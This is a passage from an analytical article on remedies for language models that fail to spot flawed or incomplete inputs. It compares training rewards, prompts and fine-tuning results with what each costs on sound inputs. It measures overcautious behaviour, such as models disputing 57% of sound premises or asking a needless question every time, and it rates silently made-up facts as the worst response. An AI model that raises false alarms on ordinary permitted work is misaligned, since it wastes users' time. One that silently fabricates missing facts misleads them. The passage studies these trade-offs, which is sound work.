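| Gives the answer as a formula with the fact unknown | 0.6 |
| Says that the problem can't be answered | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
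| Makes up the fact silently | −1.0 |

Under this training, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 on the benchmark of incomplete problems, compared with 8.7 after answer-only training. With a simpler reward for saying "I don't know", it scored 48.7. Refusals appeared early in training, and questions and formulas later replaced some of them. The untrained model scored only 9.6 when prompted to express its uncertainty.

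The model lost little accuracy on sound problems. It scored 91.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93.9% after answer-only training and 88.0% with the "I don't know" reward. Tong and colleagues don't give a rate of needless questions, but it can't have exceeded 8.5% on GSM8K, since the model answered the rest correctly. The training and the benchmark rank responses the same way, which favours the method. The ranking is also debatable outside mathematics, since the sales manager might prefer a stated assumption, such as "I counted the repeated rows once", to a question.

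### What the remedies cost

Several of the remedies look good mainly because nobody tried them on sound inputs. The table puts the two sides together.

| Remedy | Effect on flawed inputs | Cost on sound inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to challenge false premises (*Two Axes of LLM Abstention*) | Disputed premises rose from 0% to 74% | Disputed 57% of sound questions |
| Cautious persona (Yan and colleagues) | From 5 points worse to 15 points better | Unknown |
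| Required question (Yan and colleagues) | 92% to 96% in the five larger models | One needless question every time |
| Request to name the defect (Yang and Wang) | More rejections in three of four models | Fewer solutions in three of four models |
| Fine-tuning on flawed questions (Zeng, Feng and colleagues) | Qwen's detection score rose from 51 to 98 | At most about 4% false alarms, on unmatched questions |
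| Reward for asking (Tong and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B scored 52, against 9 with answer-only training | 2.4 points of accuracy on GSM8K |

A required question is the most effective prompt in the table and probably the most annoying. Of the manager's 1,000 tables, 100 contain duplicates, and the assistant catches 20 of those unprompted. If a required question raised that to 95, she would catch 75 more but answer 900 needless questions, or 12 for each extra catch. The instruction to check, with a 30% false-alarm rate, would catch 55 more than the unprompted 20 and add 252 false warnings, fewer than five for each extra catch. She would choose the required question only if missing a duplicate were much worse for her than spending the time to answer.

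The number of false alarms also depends on the model. In a test of database queries in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 64 of 75 defective queries and wrongly flagged 5 of 15 correct ones. A DeepSeek reasoning model found 67 and flagged none of the correct ones. Fifteen correct queries are too few to rank the two models, but a user can run a similar trial on her own data before deciding what to put in the prompt.

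Response length is a smaller concern. On flawed problems in PCBench, an instruction to check led models that answer directly to write longer responses, but led most reasoning models to write shorter ones. Consulting a blinded copy requires a second run of the model, and the user has to know which fact to remove.

### Knowing what to ask for

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, but the user has to think of the problem first. The manager might think of duplicates and add "check for duplicates" but not notice that half of the amounts in her table are in euros and half in dollars. The assistant can then follow her instruction perfectly, report no duplicates and give her a meaningless total. She may even trust the total more because the assistant found no duplicates.

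The direct questions in *Hidden in Plain Sight* have the same limitation. One request in the paper's published data is to find out whether a container is free of the chemical BPA. The matching direct question asks whether the page contains any inconsistency or contradiction regarding the task. Only a user who already doubted the page would ask that, and she could probably settle the matter by rereading it.

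Asking a model about every kind of problem would cause too many false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly flags 5% of sound inputs, independently of the others. Four checks, one for each kind of problem in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, would flag about 19% of sound inputs, and fourteen, one for each type of error in *Mis-prompt*, would flag about 51%.

A general instruction, such as "point out anything wrong with the data", doesn't require the user to guess what is wrong. Such instructions led to large gains on PCBench and ISEval, but the model still has to decide what could be wrong, and it may be unable to do that. Someone also has to think of asking for a check. A developer can add the instruction to the system prompt for every user, but then users with sound data, who are usually the majority, get false alarms.

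Developers can adjust that balance in advance through training. In a shorter experiment, Tong and colleagues varied the share of incomplete problems in the training data. Increasing it from 10% to 50% raised the model's score on incomplete problems from 28 to 53 but lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 92% to 82%.
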